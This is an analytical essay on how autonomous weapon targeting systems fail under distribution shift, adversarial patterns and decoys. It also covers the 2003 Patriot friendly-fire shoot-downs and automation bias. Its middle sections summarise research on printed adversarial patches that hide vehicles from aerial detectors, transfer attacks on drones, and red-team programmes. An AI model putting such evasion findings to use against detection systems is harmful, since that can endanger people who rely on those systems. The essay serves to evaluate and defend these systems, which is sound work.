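Part of the problem has a simple arithmetical correction. Suppose the drone makes errors in 2% of clear scenes and 20% of degraded ones, such as those with haze or failing light. If the army runs 80% of its trials in clear scenes and 20% in degraded ones, the overall error rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%.

Now reverse the mix, so that 20% of the scenes in combat are clear and 80% are degraded:

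0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%.

The drone's error rate has nearly tripled, although the drone performs no worse in either kind of scene. An army that records results separately for each condition can calculate the overall error rate for any mix it expects. If a share s of scenes are degraded, the error rate is 2% + 18% × s, so a commander who can tolerate 10% should not use the drone where more than about 44% of scenes are degraded. The commander could not work this out from the 5.6% average alone.

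Reweighting cannot produce a figure for a condition that nobody tested. If 10% of combat takes place in smoke, which the trials never included, and the rest has the 20/80 mix above, the army knows only that the overall rate is between 14.8% and 24.8%. If it leaves smoke out and reports 16.4%, it assumes that the drone does as well in smoke as it does on average elsewhere.

Even for tested conditions, the method works only if the error rate within each condition stays the same. "Degraded" in the trials may have meant morning mist over a training range, and the system may make more errors in the mist of another country in another season. The army also has to forecast how often each condition will occur in a war, and that forecast may be wrong.

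Statisticians classify shifts by what has changed. In covariate shift, the mix of scenes changes but the correct label for each picture does not, as with the haze. In label shift, the mix of objects changes, as when the drone moves to a district with forty tractors for every tank. Reweighting can handle both if the trials covered the relevant scenes and objects, but it cannot handle concept shift, in which the correct label for the same picture changes. The ICRC's bus is an example of concept shift, because it carries soldiers only for a time.

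### More pictures, real and synthetic

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data, but as Defense One points out, this is harder for armed forces to collect than for developers of driverless cars. Armed forces often have plenty of one kind of image, such as overhead footage, and very little of anything else. It is also much easier to photograph pedestrians from every side than Russian or Chinese missiles. Even with civilian vehicles they could position as needed, Liu and colleagues needed eight people for six months to collect their images and 14 people for about four more months to label them.

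Training on more varied images does not always help. In Shaya's experiments, a network trained only on images at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. Spreading the same number of training images over 15°, 30° and 60° lowered the score to 66.6%, because fewer images came from the most useful angle. More images at every angle might have changed this, but he did not test it. Very general models do not yet solve the problem either. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested detectors that search for any object a user names. They did reasonably well on tidy aerial photographs and much worse on dense ones with many similar types of vehicle. The dense photographs are harder for any detector, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the decline.

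Synthetic images are cheaper than real ones, and engineers can make them of equipment they cannot photograph. According to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), earlier work found clear gains when synthetic images supplemented real ones. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, found several studies in which varying the images helped more than making them look real. It also found that adding even a few real images can improve a detector substantially, possibly because they correct its reliance on shortcuts that exist only in the synthetic images.

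Infrared images are particularly hard to synthesise. *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) notes that heat loss, contrast and noise in rendered images differ from those in real sensor images. Eker and colleagues instead used generative models to convert colour photographs into infrared images. A colour photograph does not show whether an engine is warm, so any engine heat in the converted image is invented. Their best mixture of converted and greyscale images raised the detector's score on the low-altitude collection from 25.6 to 41.6, about 60% of the improvement from real infrared images. One generative model made the detector worse because it sometimes moved the vehicles, so their labels no longer matched their positions.

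These gains depended on colour photographs from the new collection. An army could use the method only in places it had already filmed, for example by flying a camera over a district before a war.

Synthetic images may be more useful for testing than for training. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that existing collections of aerial photographs cannot show why a detector fails in a new region, because too many things differ at once. Simpson's test had the same problem. In a simulator, engineers can change one thing and keep the rest constant. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) does this with six sets of simulated aerial images that differ in their weather. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses but less good at estimating real-world error rates because, as Hofmeijer and colleagues say of synthetic tests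 generally, the results depend on how faithful the simulation is.

According to the review, broader training data is more likely to include the conditions of use but cannot guarantee this, because nobody can list those conditions in advance.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

If engineers cannot prepare a model for everything, they can try to make it stop when it encounters something new. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) argues that AI in weapons must be able to indicate when its confidence is low. Since a classifier's confidence score can be high even for an unfamiliar object, such as a fallen tree, engineers add a separate detector that measures how far an input lies from the training data.

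*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes two ways to detect distribution shift. The first gives each picture its own anomaly score. The second uses a statistical test to check whether a batch of recent pictures, taken as a whole, differs from the reference data. A batch can reveal a gradual change that no single picture would, but it takes time to gather, and the test does not identify which pictures the model will get wrong.

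Judging pictures one at a time means choosing how many false alarms to accept. For example, a detector might flag 95% of unfamiliar pictures and 10% of familiar ones. If 100 of every 2,000 pictures are unfamiliar in peacetime, the detector flags 95 of them and misses 5. It also flags 190 familiar pictures, so two flags in three are false. If half the pictures are unfamiliar in wartime, the detector flags 1,050 of the 2,000, so more than half the time the drone is stopped from attacking. It also misses 50 unfamiliar pictures, ten times as many as in peacetime.

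The 95% is a test result, so it too can fail to generalise. Engineers need unfamiliar pictures to measure it, and the 2026 case study uses aerial photographs from two collections that its classifier did not train on. An army would have to use pictures from the unusual conditions it had anticipated, so the figure would be weak evidence about conditions it had not anticipated.

A detector that flags unfamiliar images does not reliably identify the model's errors. The drone may correctly recognise a tank in unusual light, in which case stopping is unnecessary. The danger is that the model misclassifies an image the detector does not flag. A tractor in churned mud combines two things the model has seen many times, so the detector may miss the error when the model relies on the mud and classifies the tractor as a tank.

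Shaya suggests a simpler check for radar that needs no extra model. The software has the aircraft's viewing angle, so it can look up the nearest angle in the reference collection for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. This would catch many of the errors in his experiments, but it would miss any vehicle type that is not in the collection, since that type is never a candidate. An autonomous weapon also has no analyst to check the image, so it would have to either hold its fire or give up its autonomy for that attack.

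### Keeping to tested conditions

The last remedy is to use the weapon only inside its operating envelope. This is practical for angle, height, time of day and type of sensor, because the drone can measure or record them and its software can block attacks outside the limits. If the Air Force program had had such a limit, the software could have rejected the overhead images without analysing them.

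Setting the limits requires data that may not exist. Shaya's results suggest that a 15° gap is already too much for a weapon, but they cannot show whether 5° is safe, because the collection has images only at 15° intervals. Other limits are hard to enforce because the drone has no instrument for them. A thermometer can measure air temperature, but no simple sensor can detect that the trees are denser than those in the training images, or that those images don't include the local model of tractor.

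A strict envelope can also leave few conditions in which the weapon may be used. Liu and colleagues' collection is among the most varied of its kind, yet they gathered most of it between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., in light wind and without rain. Radar works through rain, but an army that relied on this collection would have little evidence of how well its software recognised a wet vehicle on wet ground.

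## Patterns and decoys designed to mislead a detector

An army can choose not to fly its drone in the rain, but it cannot keep the drone away from enemies who try to deceive it, because the drone's job is to find them. Those enemies can repaint their tanks, cover them, or build wooden copies. The test statistics discussed so far do not account for an opponent who deliberately chooses the conditions in which the drone performs badly.

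### The average and the worst case

Suppose the army tests its drone on tanks in 50 paint patterns. With 49 of them the drone detects 94% of the tanks, and with the last it detects only 40%. If dᵢ is the detection rate with pattern i, the average over n patterns is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n,

which here is (49 × 94% + 40%) / 50, or 92.9%. The worst case is

min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ),

which is 40%. The 92.9% is correct, and it would be a good forecast if the enemy drew his paint by lottery. An enemy who knows about the last pattern will put it on every tank, and the drone will then miss 60 tanks in a hundred instead of 7. Reweighting the results, as the army can do for haze, does not help much. It requires a forecast of the mix of patterns, and the enemy settles the mix after he has found out what works.

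An enemy also has a good chance of finding a paint scheme that defeats the model. Suppose one in 10,000 does. An army that tests 3,000 schemes at random has a 74% chance of finding none that work, since (1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.74. An enemy with a copy of the model can test 100,000 schemes on a computer, and his chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000. In practice he would use a better method than random search.

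Researchers use the words "worst case" for two different quantities, and the gap between them can be large. Let L(x, a) be 1 if the model errs on picture x after alteration a, and 0 if it does not, and let E stand for the average over pictures. An opponent who has to use one alteration for all pictures can raise the error rate to

maxₐ E[L(x, a)].

One who can make a new alteration for each picture can raise it to

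E[maxₐ L(x, a)],

which is never smaller. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured both in simulated overhead views of vehicles. A single printable decal succeeded in 10 of 24 views. Decals fitted separately to each view succeeded in all 24. A real tank wears the same paint from one second to the next, so only the first figure could describe it, and a validator who reads a frightening attack score should check which of the two it is.

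### Cardboard boxes and wooden launchers

Fooling a detector may not require a computed pattern. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes engineers on a DARPA project who spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and asked eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed himself in the branches of a fir tree.

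Scharre heard the story from a DARPA official, and it is an anecdote about one prototype. Still, eight trials were enough to expose a serious weakness. If the attempts were independent, eight evasions in eight attempts put the 95% upper bound on the detection rate against such tricks at 31%. The Marines knew nothing about the model's parameters, but they guessed correctly that the engineers had trained it only on people walking.

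Soldiers have long used camouflage and decoys, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists among the permitted ruses of war. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, which by Ukrainian officials' count had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys fooled people looking at drone footage, so the problem exists even without software, though replacing the people with software may change which decoys work.

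The same article forbids killing or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but this still happens. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), a study of how to defend ports against explosive drone boats, cites confirmed attacks in the Red Sea in which Yemen's Houthi forces used fishing boats as camouflage. Boats in these attacks have carried dummies, which can make them look crewed. Ordinary fishermen work the same coast every day, and a defender who has been deceived once has a reason to suspect the next fishing boat. Retraining the detector to catch disguised boats may well make it mark more real fishing boats as hostile.

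### Printed patterns seen from above

Adversarial patterns are a more technical kind of camouflage. Researchers use a model's outputs to search for a pattern that lowers the model's score for "vehicle" or "person", then print the result. These patterns can work extremely well in tests on a computer, but surprisingly few trials address whether they work on a vehicle outdoors, seen from the air.

Three studies do, or come close: *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), and Shrestha and colleagues' work with printed decals.

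| Trial | Vehicles | Distance | Sample | Effect of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 3 real cars | about 40 m and 60 m | 5,783 frames | confidence 25% to 80% lower |
| Hartnett and colleagues | 1 real Jeep | mostly 120 m | 22 videos | none in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 2 die-cast models | equivalent to 21–49 m | 21 pairs of photographs | no vehicle lost |

The first row looks like the best evidence that these attacks work outdoors. Du and colleagues put printed sheets on or around cars and filmed them from above, in sun and shade. The sheets lowered the detector's confidence, which is not the same as lowering its detection rate. If a detector reports everything that scores above 0.5, a car that starts at 0.9 is still detected after a 25% drop (to 0.68) but missed after an 80% drop (to 0.18). In the car park the drop was 79% for a blue car in shade and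 25% for a white one in the sun. The sample is also smaller than its 5,783 frames suggest, because at 25 frames a second they amount to less than four minutes of video, and they show only three cars.

The outdoor results in Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) match those of Du and colleagues in all eleven rows, and the table cites the earlier work, so there is still only one outdoor trial. Woo and Lee's digital tests are new and more informative. A computed pattern on the car cut the detector's mean average precision from 56 to 6. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so about 36 of the 50 points lost came from covering part of the car with something odd. They also report that the arrangement that did best on screen did not do best outdoors.

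Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, concluded that the real-world threat from such patterns "may be overstated". They hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep round a property in the Californian desert, with patterns on the Jeep and on the ground beside its route. They found no frame in which a pattern worked as intended, although the same patterns had worked well in digital tests, where one cut a detector's score from 0.71 to 0.02. They checked for simple mistakes, but the printed patterns did produce false detections in close-up phone photographs, and digital versions pasted into the desert images also worked.

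The attack that Hartnett and colleagues tested was not very good, which limits how far one should follow their conclusions. They designed one set of patterns on satellite images, at a scale where each pattern would have been 48 metres across, and then printed them on paper 1.2 metres across. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern to 89.5% of its size was enough to remove its effect. Training some patterns to tolerate changes of size did not help, which counts in the sceptics' favour. Still, the trial mainly shows that a modestly funded team could not mislead the detector in one attempt. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that their investigation was not comprehensive, though they suspect that even vastly greater resources would not produce patterns that work in a wide range of conditions.

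Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals more carefully, using only colours that they had measured their printer could reproduce. In the 21 pairs of photographs taken from heights within the simulated range, the decals never hid a vehicle from the detector. The formula used earlier for the drone's failure rate after a test with no failures gives a 95% upper bound of 13.3% on the decals' success rate. The simulation had predicted 12.1% for near-vertical views, which is below that bound, so the trial cannot show that the decals work less well in reality than in simulation. The 21 pairs also came from only seven poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the bound rises to about 35%.

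Their simulations explain much of the disagreement between the other trials. Against a model that labels every pixel, the decal succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up, in 18% from 30 to 40 metres, and in 4% from 50 to 63 metres. From further away, each pixel covers more of the decal and its finer detail blurs. Success also fell as the view became more slanted, from 29% within 10° of straight down to zero beyond 60°. On these numbers, a decal of this size would rarely fool a drone that chooses targets from 500 metres up, like the one in the army's contract, unless the drone had a very long lens, but it might more often fool one that searches at treetop height.

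Other published physical tests use scale models or much shorter distances. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) printed its patterns on 1:24 models of a car, which look as large from one metre away as the real car does from 24 metres. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected its patterns onto model vehicles fixed to a whiteboard. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) ran 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle, and its printed patches worked best from 1 to 1.5 metres. *VFACamou* (2026) tested its patterns outdoors, using a drone to film a person in patterned clothes. It charts success rates for five detectors but gives neither the distances nor the number of trials, so readers can't calculate error bars for those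 rates.

Another reason to discount many attack scores is that any object placed on a vehicle can cause some of the detector's failures, whatever its pattern. Shrestha and colleagues compared their optimised decals with an unoptimised decal of the same size. The optimised decals succeeded 3% to 7% of the time against four detectors, and the unoptimised one 1% to 5%. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success therefore came from having any object there. Validators should want this comparison in every report, because failures caused by the pattern and failures caused by covering the vehicle need different remedies. If a detector fails when something covers part of the roof, a tarpaulin will defeat it as well as any optimised pattern, and it needs more training pictures of partly covered vehicles.

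### What the enemy has to know

Most of these attacks are designed with full access to the model, known as the white-box setting. An enemy does not normally have the other side's software, and patterns tend to work less well against a model they were not designed for. Reifschneider found that digital patterns on boat hulls hid a boat from a shore camera in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the camera's model.

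Patterns do not always lose much of their effect against detectors they were not designed for, though. The pattern in *VFACamou* succeeded in 93% of digital tests against the detector used to design it, and in 40% to 96% against seven others. Commercial and military developers often start from the same few public models, which should help an attacker who has to guess which one a weapon uses. In a war, the attacker may be able to find out from captured drones, since some crash largely intact on the attacker's side of the front line.

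*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence against the claim that physical attacks fail outdoors and require inside knowledge. The study tested small drones that use a camera to follow a person at a set distance. A printed pattern that the person carried made the drone misjudge the distance and fly closer. The attack worked every time on a drone the researchers had built themselves, with a tracking model they knew. It also worked on three commercial drones whose software they did not have, well enough that they could capture the drone or make it crash.

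This result came from complete machines in flight, and it is strong evidence that such attacks can work outside digital images. However, Xie and colleagues mainly considered tracking within 20 metres. Their result also concerns a drone that has already locked onto its target, whereas the Jeep in the desert had to escape a detector that was looking for vehicles in general. A weapon may well have to detect a target and then track it, and a test of its tracking provides little evidence about its detection.

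Hartnett and colleagues also argue that an attack matters only if the attacker has no easier way to get the same result, a point that seems to deserve more attention than it gets. Somebody who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can throw a sheet over the sign. Cheap decoys and camouflage already exist, and Hartnett and colleagues did not test whether computed patterns would work better. Their argument is a good reason to worry less about computed patterns, but not to trust the detector, because easier methods, such as a cardboard box, also fool it. The argument also depends on somebody noticing the pattern. A tank covered in garish squares would make a human gunner suspicious, but an autonomous weapon has no gunner, so the enemy can make its tanks look as strange as it likes.

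### Adding a second sensor

The sceptics' other main point is that real systems combine sensors, and a pattern printed to fool a camera does not affect radar. Reifschneider's port, a fair test of this point, uses a radar to track each approaching boat and a camera to label it. The system raises an alarm if the radar has a track but the camera reports no boat, so a pattern that hides a boat from the camera sets off the alarm.

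If a disguise makes the camera report a hostile boat as a fishing boat, the camera still agrees with the radar that a boat is there, and nothing happens. None of the 420 patterns that Reifschneider tested made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless, but a fishing boat full of explosives needs no pattern because it really is a fishing boat.

His answer is to compare a boat's appearance with its movement, which an attacker can change only by moving differently. The system learns how fast each type of boat usually travels and how quickly it usually closes on the guarded site. Among apparent pleasure boats making a direct run at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h), the closing-speed check flagged 94% to 95%. A check on speed alone flagged 12%, because many pleasure boats go that fast. An attacker who stays under both limits needs about 31 minutes to cover the last 11 kilometres. He can also appear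 to be sailing past and turn late, which may leave only about a minute's warning.

The attacks were simulated and added to recorded voyages, with the boats' own position broadcasts standing in for radar, so the percentages are best used to compare the checks. The false alarms matter at least as much. Using both checks, the system wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches, and 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. That is tolerable if a flag sends out a patrol boat to look, but if a flag fired a weapon, it would fire on about one in eight harmless approaches by pleasure boats. Combining sensors helps a great deal against an attacker who is hiding, but against one in disguise it gives a person time to check, which is no help when the weapon is fully autonomous and nobody is there to check.

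### Training against attacks, and proving resistance

Engineers can also harden the model itself through adversarial training. The training program searches for the small alteration to each picture that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model to get the altered picture right. In symbols, it looks for the model that minimises E[maxₐ L(x, a)], the second of the two worst cases above, whereas ordinary training minimises the plain average. In practice L is a smooth measure of error, because a program cannot easily improve a score that can only be 0 or 1. The program must repeat the search for every batch of pictures, so training takes several times as much computation.

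The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", and lets the attacker change each colour value by about 3%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a network with about 74% accuracy under attack, where an ordinary network scores close to zero. On unaltered pictures, the hardened network got about 94%, while the best ordinary ones get more than 99%. It therefore makes at least six times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures, and still fails on about a quarter of the altered ones. In a weapon, the extra mistakes on unaltered images would include mistaking tractors for targets.

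Accuracy under attack also reflects only the attacks that somebody tried, and researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had looked strong. Certified robustness is meant to solve this by proving that no attack within stated limits can succeed. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers part of a picture with a blank mask and runs the classifier, then repeats this with masks in many positions and in pairs. At least one of the masks will hide the patch completely, wherever the attacker put it. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, no patch up to the stated size can change the final answer.

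On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, only about a point less than the same network without the defence. For 62.1% of pictures, the correct label was guaranteed to withstand a square patch covering 2% of the image, but the other 22% that it labelled correctly had no such guarantee. The defence's main drawback is computing time, because it has to examine each picture dozens of times. That may take too long on a small drone with a small processor.

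The sheet that Du and colleagues put on a car's roof measured about one square metre, or about 12% of the area of an ordinary car seen from above. If the drone crops the picture to the vehicle before classifying it, as many systems do, the sheet is six times the 2% that the certificate covers. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences as a possible answer to their decals but did not test any. A certificate also rules out only one kind of change, so this one would not have applied to a somersaulting Marine.

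### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. DARPA (2019) said it created the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because defences at the time protected only against specific, predefined attacks. It wanted defences that would hold against broad classes of attack, and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

GARD's public releases were mostly tools for testing. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed where researchers can run known attacks against a defence, alter the scenario and run them again. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD improved. Hartnett and colleagues used this library to build their desert patterns. GARD also released a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes, which according to ExecutiveGov (2021) was meant partly to help researchers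 avoid common mistakes in judging their own defences. That was sensible spending, given how many of the attack scores above lack a control.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DARPA's Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The defences probably are state of the art, but the scores for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show that the state of the art falls far short of the guarantee in the programme's name.

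The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA was recruiting teams for it in 2025. The red team will test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the US military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER*, the programme's official page, states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore "remain largely unknown".

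SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA's own news service that there is no well-developed capability for assessing AI-enabled systems already on the battlefield. He is interested in how an adversary might combine different attacks. The trials above didn't test this, as they used one printed sheet and one camera. The programme should last about two years, in four stages, according to AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. DARPA's page on the programme lists its aims but no results.

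Two of its rules address the sceptics' objections. According to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* on SABER (2025), the red team must consider several sensors at once: cameras and laser ranging on the ground vehicle, and ordinary and thermal cameras on the drone. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the system under test, so that DARPA can see how much difference this makes.

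A red team's result shows only that the worst case is at least as bad as what the team achieved. If the team gets detection down from 94% to 70%, the worst case is 70% or lower, and a team with another month or a better idea might have reached 40%. If the team finds nothing, that may reflect the team's limits as well as the drone's robustness. Comparisons between levels of access to the model are easier to use. If detection stays at 90% against a team that knows nothing about the model but falls to 50% against one that has a copy, the army can estimate how much detection it would lose when the first drone comes down intact in enemy territory. It also has a reason to have a different model ready before that happens.

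## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and the value of explanations

The American Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and killed both of its crew, and on 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. No enemy had deceived the batteries in either case. Patriot's software classified tracks by rules that engineers had written, not by machine learning. The accidents therefore cannot show how a neural network fails, but they do show how much it helps when people can read the reasons for what a weapon does.

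In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) looks back on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which probably makes it a LAWS under the GGE's characterisation. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, and the Army fielded it in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode.

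Ballistic missiles leave people too little time to run an engagement by hand, so in 1991 crews switched the Patriot to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the known dangers of such automation and urged the Army's developers to be cautious, without success.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot crew's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at them. According to the British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station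 sends a radio signal and a friendly aircraft answers with a code. They got no answer and fired in self-defence.

The inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them by starting its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the Patriot crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

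The IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. The battery could check the encrypted code, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, though a power failure could well have stopped the Tornado's Mode 1 replies too.

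US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a military news release. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful to a validator because transponders sometimes fail, and a weapon that shares the sky with thousands of aircraft has to cope when one does. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, accordingly makes a second way of identifying aircraft a basic requirement, along with the ability to stop an engagement once it has begun.

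### The F/A-18

There are conflicting accounts of the second accident. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's version, that two batteries and a command centre mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Each site's report made operators at the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary did not explain how operators had confused an aircraft with a much faster missile.

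Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, which came from neither a real missile nor the aircraft. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile at the end of the track but did find the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. His account would explain the confusion over speed. He gives no technical evidence for it, but the Arms Control Association, an American research group, described a report on the war that also named interference as a possible contributor.

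According to Hawley, a precaution taken after the first accident contributed to the second. Commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Either he did not know this or he forgot it under pressure.

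### Why most alarms can be false

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the software. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, thought this training suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

The proportion of hostile tracks, called the base rate, determines how far a crew should trust a "hostile" label. Let b be the base rate, s the share of hostile tracks that the software catches, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of friendly tracks that it labels hostile. The probability that a track labelled hostile really is hostile is

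s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

Suppose one track in 10,000 is hostile, and the software catches every hostile track but also labels 0.1% of friendly tracks as hostile. Out of 10,000 tracks, it will label about 11 as hostile, and about ten of those will be friendly. Most of its "hostile" labels will therefore be wrong, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all tracks correctly.

In a mass attack where half the tracks are hostile, 99.9% of the same software's "hostile" labels are correct. A crew trained for that attack has good reason to trust the label, but that trust is disastrous when nearly everything in the air is friendly.

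The real system's rate of fatal errors was far below 0.1%, with two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But Patriots engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their eleven engagements killed friendly aircrew. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports that the American television programme *60 Minutes* counted three attacks on friendly targets in 12 uses. In the third friendly-fire incident that the Defense Science Board describes, however, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The software probably made many more false alarms than the two that ended in deaths. Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a battery, said crews saw false missile tracks, some of which were friendly aircraft and some nothing at all.

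A second battery's label adds strong evidence if its errors are independent of the first's. Two batteries that each have a 0.1% false-alarm rate would then both mislabel only one friendly track in a million, and a track that both label hostile would be hostile 99% of the time. If the same cause misleads both, the second label adds nothing and the probability stays at 9%. The batteries that tracked the F/A-18 used the same kind of radar and software, and may have suffered the same interference, so the operators should have given the batteries' agreement much less weight than they did.

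A validator cannot easily prove that a false-alarm rate is low enough. If one track in 10,000 is hostile, the false-alarm rate must be about one in 90,000 for nine in ten "hostile" labels to be right. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 270,000 independent friendly tracks without a false alarm, more than six times the number of sorties in the war.

The tests would also have to match the wartime density of batteries and aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that the deployed batteries, about 60 in all, had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Its public summary mentions no trial near that density. It says that Mode 4, the system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF), had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the panel was puzzled why this had never led to a robust fix. For IFF, at least, evidence of the problem existed before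 the war, and the Army went ahead without acting on it.

### One minute of panic

Even a crew that knew the base rate would have had trouble acting on it. After the accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks this is close to impossible. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and they lose the skills they would need to take over from it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills officers needed to track other aircraft had deteriorated after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

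In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol said that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an aeroplane. This rule uses the base rate correctly, but on its own it would not have saved either aircraft, because the crews' displays showed them as missiles.

Automation bias affects civilians as well as soldiers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, whose apparent competence varied, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

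Horowitz and Kahn's result is only weak evidence that an army should give its operators a thorough education in AI instead of a short course, because they measured the knowledge people already had and did not train anybody. Their participants were also members of the public, not operators responding to an apparent missile attack.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of bad advice more directly. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70% on their first guesses to about 50% after they had considered the robot's advice.

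### Would an explanation have helped?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol on a screen. Suppose the display had also shown the software's reasons, which were that the track's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile and that there was no Mode 4 reply. Both statements would have been true, but they would also have fitted a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder coming in to land. A crew with a minute to decide might well have taken them as confirmation that the track was a missile.

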